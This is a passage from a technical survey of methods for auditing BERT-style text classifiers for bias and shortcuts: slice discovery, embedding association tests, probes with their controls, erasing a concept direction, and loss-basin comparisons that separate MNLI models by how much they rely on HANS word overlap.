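The manifold-compactness method links each text to its nearest neighbours. It then gives each text a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

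$$\max_{w} \; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is 1 if text $j$ is one of text $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ texts that the slice may contain, and $\lambda$ sets how much the links count. The first sum is larger when the texts in the slice have high losses, and the second is larger when the slice is densely connected. The slice can be long and curved, whereas a spotlight is always a ball.

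Both newer methods beat Domino on versions of its benchmark. InfEmbed had higher precision in eight of nine comparisons, and the method from Yu and colleagues did for all three types of slice they tested. They didn't compare their method with InfEmbed, and the benchmark contains no text, so it isn't clear which method is best for BERT.

### Text classifiers in 2025 and 2026

*BehaviorBox* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict the next word, and notes that earlier methods were mostly for images and a few narrow text tasks. But some recent results exist for encoders like BERT.

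Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a set of online comments. The model recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the slice their method found. Its accuracy was 48.6% on the slice found by Spotlight and 56.1% on the one found by Domino, two other slice-finding methods. To describe their slice, they gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten other toxic comments. They concluded that the model tends to miss toxic comments that defend minority groups. The ten comments suggest this explanation but are too few to confirm it.

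*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) used slices to improve DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer encoder. The method clustered the training texts by meaning and by the model's predictions, found labels that were too rare in each cluster, and had a language model write more examples of them. The researchers measured accuracy on real groups that the method had not used, such as the communities targeted in HateXplain's social media posts. On HateXplain, the worst group's accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 56.4% for GEORGE and 56.7% for the best alternative. On two other classification datasets, the gains over the best alternative were 0.3 and 1.5 points. The results are averages over five seeds, but the gains are small compared with the differences between seeds in earlier experiments on HateXplain.

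A small amount of human labelling can make the search easier. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program repeatedly picks a comment for a person to label as inside or outside the slice. Using vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, it learned to recognise slices about women or Christians from a few hundred labels. A slice of comments that readers disagreed with was harder. The best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy on it after 250 labels, 2% of those available, but needed careful tuning. The researchers had defined all of these slices in advance, so the experiment did not test whether the program could discover a new one.

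### Weak slices and strong concepts

The main objection to slice discovery is that a model can do badly on a discovered slice and still do well overall on the examples that fit the slice's description. Suppose 500 reviews mention returning a product and a model gets 25 of them wrong, the same 5% error rate as everywhere else. A method that looks for errors might select 20 of those 25. An auditor who sees only those 20 could easily conclude that the model can't handle reviews about returns, even though it gets 95% of them right.

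Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw such false conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photos, or slices, in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some slices came from Domino, some came from a method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's mistakes. For each slice, a student described a kind of photo the model might do badly on. The researchers then gathered more photos that fit the description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

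Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen mistakes, and about a quarter of the descriptions based on it were still wrong.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fit most of the photos in a slice. When at least 15 of the 20 photos in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice fit the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from these methods. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices. Photos are quicker to compare than texts, so auditors of a text classifier may well find describing slices harder.

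The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' results for a BERT-base model that sorts news articles into four topics. The model had 93% accuracy on 7,600 test articles. InfEmbed found nine slices, totalling 452 articles, on which the model had 3% accuracy. These slices contain about 440 of its 475 mistakes. Accuracy on them is low mainly because InfEmbed uses the true labels to separate mistakes from correct answers. In one slice of 45 articles, the model labelled every business story as world news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that country names may have misled it. To test this, they would need the error rate on all business stories that name a country. In another slice, the model labelled technology stories as business, but many were about company profits or products, so the test labels may be wrong.

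Semantic data slicing makes this kind of check easier. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to answer a question about every item in a dataset, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" The auditor can then calculate the error rate for all texts related to that concept, including those a keyword search would miss. Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 known groups in four datasets. According to the original group labels, classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the groups. Using the language model's labels instead identified all seven, with one false positive.

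This worked even though many of the labels were wrong. Their F1 score averaged 75.9% in the best set-up and 59.2% on CivilComments. Checking 6,000 comments for one concept cost between $0.26 and $9.56 with language models, compared with an estimated $432 with human annotators. Those models are now old, so current ones would probably label the texts more accurately.

### Biases that cause no labelled errors

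Slice discovery can only find a bias that makes the model disagree with the labels. If a shortcut gives the right label for every text in the test set, it creates no high-loss region. Wang and colleagues list as a major limitation that the evaluation data must contain the kind of error the auditor wants to find.

The labels can also share the model's bias. If annotators marked harmless comments about a religion as toxic, a model that learned to do the same has a low loss on those comments. The search may even find a cluster of errors in a model that correctly classifies them as harmless, because its predictions disagree with the labels.

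Methods that use losses can detect some biases that don't change any predicted labels. In the earlier example of a comment whose probability of "harmless" drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60. Spotlight could find a region of such comments, but a search for low accuracy would miss it. Neither would detect an association between gender and profession that has no effect on the task.

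As d'Eon and colleagues point out, Spotlight can reveal systematic errors but can't prove that a model has none. To look for associations that cause no errors, an auditor can train a probe for a named attribute.

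## Measuring whether a representation encodes bias

A model's vectors can carry information about gender, race or a shortcut even if its predictions don't reveal it. Association tests check for this information by comparing the similarity of vectors. Probes are models trained to predict the property from the vectors.

### Embedding association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment in which people sort words as fast as they can. They are much faster when labeling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction times with similarities between word embeddings, which are vectors computed from the contexts in which each word appears.

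The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, the association is

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of words in the two sets.

WEAT then compares two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$:

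$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average associations of the words in $X$ and in $Y$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together.

Here is an invented example with two men's and two women's names.

| Name | Mean similarity to "office" and "salary" | Mean similarity to "home" and "wedding" | Association |
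|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Paul | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Amy | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Lisa | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The men's names average 0.2 and the women's −0.2, a difference of 0.4. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.224, so the effect size $d$ is 0.4 / 0.224 = 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. If every association were a hundred times weaker, the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and $d$ would still be 1.79. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the associations separate the two groups of names, not how strong the associations are.

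A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. There are six ways to split four names into two pairs, and the real split gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even an effect size close to the maximum is not significant with so few words. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 splits, so the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text, and found every human bias they looked for. The effect size was 1.50 for the association of flowers, rather than insects, with pleasant words, and 1.41 for European American names rather than African American ones. They warn against comparing these numbers with effect sizes from human subjects, because the variation here is between words, not people. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*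 (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Adapting the test to BERT

GloVe has one vector per word, but BERT computes a different vector for the same word in each sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and "There is love" and runs WEAT on the vectors for the whole sentences. Other researchers changed the context or compared a different quantity.

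| Method | Context for each word | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT, sentence version | Templates | Vectors for whole sentences |
| SEAT, word version | Templates | The word's own vector within the sentence |
| CEAT | Random Reddit comments | The word's own vector, averaging effect sizes over 10,000 samples |
| LPBS | Templates with masked words | BERT's probabilities for the masked words |

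LPBS, the log probability bias score, comes from *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019). To test whether BERT links men to maths, an auditor masks the first word of "He likes math" and notes the probability of "he". The auditor then masks "math" as well and notes the probability again, to allow for "he" being a common word anyway. If the invented probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20 for "he", and 0.10 both times for "she", the score is

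$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.41$$

On SEAT, BERT looked less biased than older models. With sentence templates, the effect size for the association of men's and women's names with career and family words was 0.08 for BERT and 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors. But May and colleagues caution that this doesn't show BERT is unbiased, because the test can detect bias but can't rule it out. BERT's results were also inconsistent across tests that should agree. The p-value was 0.00001 for the association of gender with maths versus art, but 0.14 for science versus art. May and colleagues suspect that BERT may not represent each word list as one coherent concept, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these models.

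### Coding errors and design choices

Husse and Spitz (2022) reran all four methods in *Mind Your Bias*. The results below are for men's and women's names with career and family words. ELMo is a language model slightly older than BERT.

| Model | Method | Published effect size | Replicated effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | SEAT, sentence version | −0.38 | 1.38 |
| ELMo | SEAT, word version | −0.10 | 1.41 |
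| ELMo | CEAT | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| BERT | SEAT, sentence version | −0.34 | 1.05 |
| BERT | SEAT, word version | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| BERT | CEAT | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| BERT | LPBS | 1.12 | 0.54 |

A coding error explains the changes in ELMo's SEAT scores. ELMo's software takes a list of words, but the original SEAT code gave it the sentence as a single string, so ELMo processed each letter as a separate word. The word version used the same code, so it had the same error. With the error fixed, the three methods give almost the same result for ELMo. The error also weakens part of May and colleagues' case against cosine similarity, because some of their strangest results came from ELMo.

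The error didn't affect BERT, but its score on the sentence version still moved from −0.34 in the published results to 1.05 in Husse and Spitz's, from a mildly reversed stereotype to a strong stereotype in the usual direction. Husse and Spitz describe their BERT results for this version as only slightly different from the published ones, and think that cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model probably explain the change. If templates and model versions can change a score this much, a single SEAT score is weak evidence of whether a model encodes bias.

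Other design choices had similar effects. Replacing men's and women's names with words like "man" and "daughter" cut BERT's score on the sentence version from 1.05 to 0.18. For flowers and insects, the published LPBS score was 0.87, but Husse and Spitz got 0.41 with a similarly shortened word list and 0.09 with the full one. The two versions of SEAT share the same templates and differ only in which vector they use, yet their scores across eight bias tests on BERT had a correlation of −0.44. Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors over sentence vectors, but they could not settle whether templates or real sentences are better.

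### Probes and their controls

A probe needs texts labelled with the property of interest, such as the gender of the person described. The model's weights stay fixed. The auditor runs the texts through the model, collects a vector $h$ for each one and usually trains a linear classifier on them:

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in representation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far each vector lies along that direction. If the probe predicts the property well on new texts, the vectors contain information about the property that is easy to extract.

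High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a representation encodes bias, because the probe may have learned the task itself or picked up a quirk of the dataset. Auditors can run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights to see how much of the property it recovers without training. They can also shuffle the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a control in which each word gets an arbitrary label. If the probe can learn these labels too, its success on the real property may be memorisation. If the texts come from templates, sentences from one template should not appear in both the training and the test data.

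Another control is to measure how quickly the probe learns. Suppose someone has to send 1,000 yes-or-no labels to a colleague who already has the vectors. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. With a probe, the sender transmits a first batch of labels, and both people train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, which takes fewer bits if the predictions are good. They retrain after each batch. If the total is 250 bits, the compression is 1,000 / 250 = 4. A probe that needs many examples to become accurate gets a lower compression than one that learns quickly, even if both end up equally accurate.

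### Less biased predictions from more biased representations

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) uses compression to study the shortcuts that HANS targets. A probe predicts from BERT's vector for a sentence pair whether the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI with methods meant to discourage the shortcut.

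These methods use a second, weak model that learns mostly shortcuts, for example because it is very small. In debiased focal loss, the main model's loss on each example is

$$-(1 - p_b)^{\gamma} \log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one where it gives the right label only 20% has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut doesn't solve. Another method, product of experts, combines the two models' predictions during training, so that the main model gains little from repeating what the weak one already provides.

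| Model | Compression | Accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The last two rows use a tiny BERT as the weak model, and all figures are averages over five seeds. Fine-tuning made the shortcut feature easier to extract, and fine-tuning designed to reduce reliance on the shortcut made it easier still. On MNLI, this was true of every debiasing method Mendelson and Belinkov tried.

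They also correlated compression with improvement on challenge sets for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six of the correlations were positive, up to 0.76, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models and none is significant at the 5% level on its own. In a separate, more convincing experiment, they kept the method the same and raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, and compression rose too. Two methods were exceptions on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, where they improved accuracy on HANS but lowered compression.

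One possible explanation is that a model has to detect word overlap to stop treating it as proof that one sentence follows from another. Mendelson and Belinkov don't test this, but they agree that more extractable information isn't necessarily bad. Either way, a successful probe for a shortcut is poor evidence that the model's predictions rely on that shortcut.

### Separable classes behind wrong answers

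Probes can also test whether a model's representations encode the right answer when its output is wrong. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the paper that introduced CheckList), fine-tuned BERT and two related models on MNLI. They then kept the encoder fixed and fitted a new linear boundary to its vectors for each challenge set.

| Test set | Model | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy of new boundary | New boundary, shuffled labels |
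|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 84.4% | 82.4% | 48.0% |
| HANS | BERT | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| Numerical reasoning | BERT | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |
| Numerical reasoning | DistilBERT | 35.1% | 96.3% | 51.5% |

On the numerical test, which has three possible labels, DistilBERT's own accuracy was close to chance, but a linear boundary could separate the classes almost perfectly. On HANS, most of the vectors lay in the region that the classifier labels "follows", with the two classes in separate parts of it. Two BERT models from different seeds had 67.6% and 52.8% accuracy on HANS but nearly the same separability, 95.5% and 95.0%. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder learns the relevant distinctions reliably and that the classifier on top draws its boundaries in the wrong place. On this view, much of the variation in HANS scores between seeds comes from the final layer.

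In the shuffled-label control, a boundary should score about 50% on new HANS examples. It scored 56.2%, which suggests that the researchers fitted and scored it on some of the same examples. This inflates the results, but not by nearly enough to explain the 95.6%.

A bigger problem is that HANS is generated from templates, and all the pairs from one template have the same label. A boundary could separate the classes by recognising sentence structures, without any information about entailment. Testing the boundary on templates that weren't used to fit it would help show whether it does this. Delbari and Pilehvar's best counterargument is that separability rose as they fine-tuned BERT on more of MNLI, which suggests that separability is related to learning the task.

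The result also doesn't extend to every task. For a BERT fine-tuned on Quora questions, a new boundary reached only 61.4% on PAWS, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels. A linear classifier can barely separate the classes using these vectors, so the final layer isn't the main problem here.

### Removing a direction

If a property corresponds to a direction in representation space, an obvious remedy is to remove that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this for word embeddings in 2016. They estimated a gender direction $g$ of length 1 from pairs like "he" and "she", and subtracted each neutral word's component along it:

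$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\, g$$

After this step, "nurse" is no closer to the female end of that direction than to the male end. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that words with similar gender associations still clustered together in the debiased embeddings, and that a classifier could recover those associations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that word vectors have two coordinates and the first is the gender direction. "Nurse" is at (−0.6, −0.5), "receptionist" at (−0.5, −0.6) and "captain" at (0.6, 0.5). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves −0.5, −0.6 and 0.5 in the second, so "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and far from "captain". A test that measures only the gender direction would find no bias, even though the words are still grouped by gender stereotype.

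*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the removal. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then projects every vector onto the space at right angles to the classifier's direction. The rounds continue until a new classifier, trained on the projected vectors, does no better than chance. In the example, the second round would remove the second coordinate. A fixed number of rounds does not guarantee complete removal, and each round also deletes any other information along the removed direction.

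LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the job in one step. It relies on the fact that if two groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, including the standard training loss for classifiers. For such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss at the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average, a classifier that always gives its output for that point does at least as well. LEACE calculates the smallest change to the vectors, in terms of mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal:

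$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors, $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled group averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee is exact for the data used to calculate the averages and approximate for new texts. It doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. For example, if one group's vectors are all at 0 and the other's are split evenly between −1 and 1, both averages are 0, but a classifier that squares the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. BERT's layers are also nonlinear, so later layers may still be able to use a property erased this way from an early layer.

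### When a weak probe result is uninformative

A probe may find nothing because the model doesn't encode the property or because the audit was too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) develops a theory to tell these cases apart. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains a marker of the group, such as "he" or "Muslim". The vectors for these texts form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, with centres $s$ standard deviations apart. Texts without a marker form a third cloud halfway between them, and their vectors are unrelated to the label.

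Under these assumptions, the highest AUC that any probe can reach is

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUC compares random pairs of texts, one from each group, and the three terms cover pairs in which both, one or neither has a marker. If $s$ is large, the probe ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one text has a marker and guesses otherwise, so the formula simplifies to $1 - (1-\alpha)^2/2$. That gives 1 if every text has a marker, 0.755 if 30% do and 0.549 if 5% do.

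In an audit of 100 held-out texts, half from each group, the score of a probe that is only guessing has a standard error of about 0.058. If 5% of the texts have a marker, even a perfect probe would on average score less than one standard error above chance. The formula implies that detecting the signal with 80% probability at the 5% significance level requires about 870 held-out texts. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result from a smaller audit as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

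The theory also predicts that curvature can prevent linear probes from detecting a property. If the vectors lie on a sphere, the straight-line distance between two groups of them can't exceed the sphere's diameter, however far apart they are along its surface. Hai and Li confirmed this prediction on artificial data, but their curvature estimates for real models were too imprecise to test it strictly.

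They tested the rest of the theory on BERT-base, four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer generative model. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they built 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in the marker. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had one, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. Across different shares of marked sentences, the prediction was typically off by 0.015. The errors were largest for BERT-base, at 0.025 to 0.048, probably because its probes needed more training data to approach the maximum. Nonlinear probes usually did worse than linear ones.

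This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hai and Li gave the unmarked sentences random labels, which no probe could predict, so the experiment's design guaranteed much of the drop in AUC. Because $s$ was at least 8 in every model, the predicted curves were also almost identical, and the test hardly depended on the models' geometry.

A perfect score on marked sentences is also not evidence of social bias, because any model that understands English has to represent the difference between "he" and "she". In a more direct test of bias, they applied the gender probe trained on marked sentences to 160 sentences that mentioned a profession but no gender. It separated professions that employ mostly men from those that employ mostly women, with an AUC of 0.82 for BERT-base and between 0.69 and 0.87 across the six models. The direction that distinguishes "he" from "she" therefore partly distinguishes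 stereotypically male from stereotypically female jobs.

So the theory's assumption about unmarked texts often won't hold. When Hai and Li made the labels of the unmarked sentences follow the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as markers became rare, instead of falling towards 0.5. A probe on real text can therefore score above chance by using stereotypes.

In their experiments with BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, the last layer was never the best for finding rare markers. The best layer was often one of the first two, and choosing the best layer raised the AUC by up to 0.06.

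### Representation scores and bias in applications

Developers often want a representation score to predict how a finished system will treat people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) compared WEAT scores for word embeddings with performance gaps between groups in pronoun resolution and hate speech detection systems built on those embeddings. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation that held for every task and language, so a low WEAT score did not guarantee a fair application. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) compared bias measures for pretrained language models and found that many disagreed with each other.

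The instability that Husse and Spitz found is one likely reason, because a score that changes with the templates can't correlate strongly with anything else. Hai and Li suggest another. Tests of representations usually use texts that all contain a group marker, whereas most texts in real use have none. In their experiments, such a test gave every model a perfect score, so it couldn't predict differences between applications. They didn't measure bias in any application, though, so this explanation is untested.

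Probes may do better than association tests. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov reduced gender bias during fine-tuning on two tasks and measured the effect on the representations. Compression was a better indicator of debiasing than a contextual version of WEAT, and it revealed some cases where the debiasing was superficial. For word overlap, by contrast, Mendelson and Belinkov found that compression rose as predictions improved. A change in compression can therefore mean different things, and an auditor has to alter the encoded information inside the model to find out whether the model's decisions depend on it.

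## Comparing models by the loss between their weights

Averaging the weights of two trained models gives a third model that lies between them in parameter space. If this model performs much worse than the original two, they may be solving the task in different ways. Applied to 100 BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI, this comparison identified a group that relied especially heavily on word overlap, without using any HANS examples.

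### Loss along a straight line

A loss surface gives the loss at every point in parameter space, much as a map gives the height of every place. Training moves a model downhill. Nobody can draw the whole surface for BERT-base, with its 110 million dimensions, but it is easy to measure the loss along a line. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models with the same design, the points between them are

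$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is the average of the two models' corresponding weights. Each point on the line is a complete model, so a researcher can run it on labelled texts and calculate its loss.

The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

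$$BH(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\,\big]$$

Suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.60. The average loss of the two original models is 0.42, so the barrier at the midpoint is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. The barrier height of the whole line is at least 0.18.

This measure can miss a hill between two dips. The next invented example has the same losses at the ends as before.

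| Share of model B in the mixture | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the end losses | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Measured loss | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The measured loss never exceeds the weighted average, so the barrier height is 0. But the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.40 between the dips at 25% and 75%. The convexity gap accounts for this rise by taking the largest barrier height on any section of the line, which here is 0.10.

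Juneja et al. (2022) introduced the convexity gap and used it to define a basin more exactly. In their definition, the loss at any weighted average of points in a basin is at most a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the weighted average of the points' losses. The convexity gap between any two models in the basin is therefore also at most $\varepsilon$. Small gaps between pairs of models don't guarantee that the models share a basin, because the loss can be low along all three lines connecting three models but high inside the triangle they form.

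### Several basins for one pretrained model

Earlier evidence, nearly all from image classifiers, suggested that models starting from the same weights would end up in the same basin. Frankle and colleagues took a network partway through training, copied it and trained the copies on differently ordered data. According to *Model Merging* (2026), copies of standard image networks ended in the same linearly connected region if they were made after a certain stage early in training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the loss is low throughout the region between the endpoints of many such runs, not just along the lines between pairs.

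Comparing models this way is informative mainly along a straight line between their weights, because researchers can usually find a curved path of low loss between any two trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that a straight path of low loss typically requires that the models share their early training or that someone first rearranges the neurons of one of them. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT share their early training.

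Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that such models can nevertheless end up in different basins. They used McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned MNLI models, and also fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on QQP and 48 times on CoLA, which tests grammaticality. The models within each set differed only in their seed.

The MNLI models were ranked by their accuracy on HANS sentence pairs where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails, and the five best and five worst were selected. For every two of these models, the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI validation examples was measured at each tenth of the line between their weights. The loss stayed low when both models were among the best or both were among the worst, but rose when one came from each group.

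The HANS loss, by contrast, fell towards the middle of the line between two of the worst models, so this basin contains models with a lower HANS loss than the trained ones. The models with lower loss were not consistently more accurate, though. A model's loss can also fall when it gives the same wrong answers with less confidence.

Next, Juneja and colleagues calculated the convexity gap for every pair of models in each set. They treated the gap as a distance and split each set into two clusters using spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items by pairwise distances. The table compares the clusters' average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The CoLA score is a correlation between true and predicted labels.

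| Task | Test data | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary validation set, accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, shortcut fails, accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP | Ordinary validation set, F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA | Sentences from the same sources, correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
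| CoLA | Sentences from other sources, correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

On MNLI, the best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored about 16% on the HANS pairs. The larger cluster averaged 30.1%, also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so both clusters used the shortcut, the smaller one more heavily.

The larger cluster also had its own shortcut, the constituent shortcut of accepting any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. Models that resisted it tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster is sensitive to syntax, including misleading syntactic cues, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They suspect that models in the smaller cluster avoid the constituent shortcut because they never learned to recognise constituents, not because they understand the sentences better.

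The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On PAWS-QQP, the difference is consistent but only 0.012. On CoLA, one model accounted for all the large convexity gaps, and it did better on unfamiliar sources than the other 47, so the unusual basin isn't always the worse one. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training script for CoLA because it produced larger barriers.

### Clusters without a challenge set

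Unlike challenge sets and paired tests, the convexity gap doesn't require someone to suspect a particular bias in advance. Juneja and colleagues formed the MNLI clusters using only the loss on ordinary validation examples, and a version that used only the training examples also predicted HANS accuracy. An auditor who didn't know about the word-overlap shortcut could therefore have discovered that 12 of the 100 models were different.

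But the clusters alone don't show how the two groups differ. HANS was needed to show that the 12 models relied more on word overlap. Without a suitable challenge set, a sensible next step would be to read the texts on which the groups most often disagree.

Comparing the models' representations can narrow down where the difference lies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports an experiment that joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, using the ten best and ten worst of the same MNLI models. When the join was early, the combined model was almost as accurate on MNLI as the originals. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy dropped sharply if the two models were from different groups, but hardly at all if they were from the same group. So the groups process sentences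 in much the same way until the last few layers. This test also used only ordinary MNLI data, but the researchers already knew from HANS which models belonged to which group.

### Sharpness and trapping

An older idea is that models generalise better if they sit in a wide, flat part of the loss surface. Sharpness measures how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than cluster membership did. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) confirms this for 50 of the same models. The correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04, even on HANS lexical overlap, where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. An auditor therefore learns little about this shortcut from the loss surface immediately around one model.

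To test whether longer training moves models out of the word-overlap basin, Juneja and colleagues clustered their QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The basins seem to trap these runs, so a developer may be able to tell early which kind of model a run will produce.

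Juneja and colleagues also found a curved path between a model from each cluster along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so high loss doesn't completely separate the clusters. The HANS loss peaked along this path, which means the region of low MNLI loss contains models that use the shortcut even more than the ones at the path's ends. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that differences in curvature can confine a model even where the loss is flat, which may explain why training doesn't move along such paths. Its experiments used image networks, so whether this applies to BERT is an open question.

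### Do the clusters just reflect accuracy or distance?

The clusters differ in ordinary accuracy as well as in HANS accuracy. On MNLI, the gap between their averages, measured in the larger cluster's standard deviations, is 2.5 on the ordinary validation set but only 1.9 on HANS. The smaller cluster may therefore just contain the worse models.

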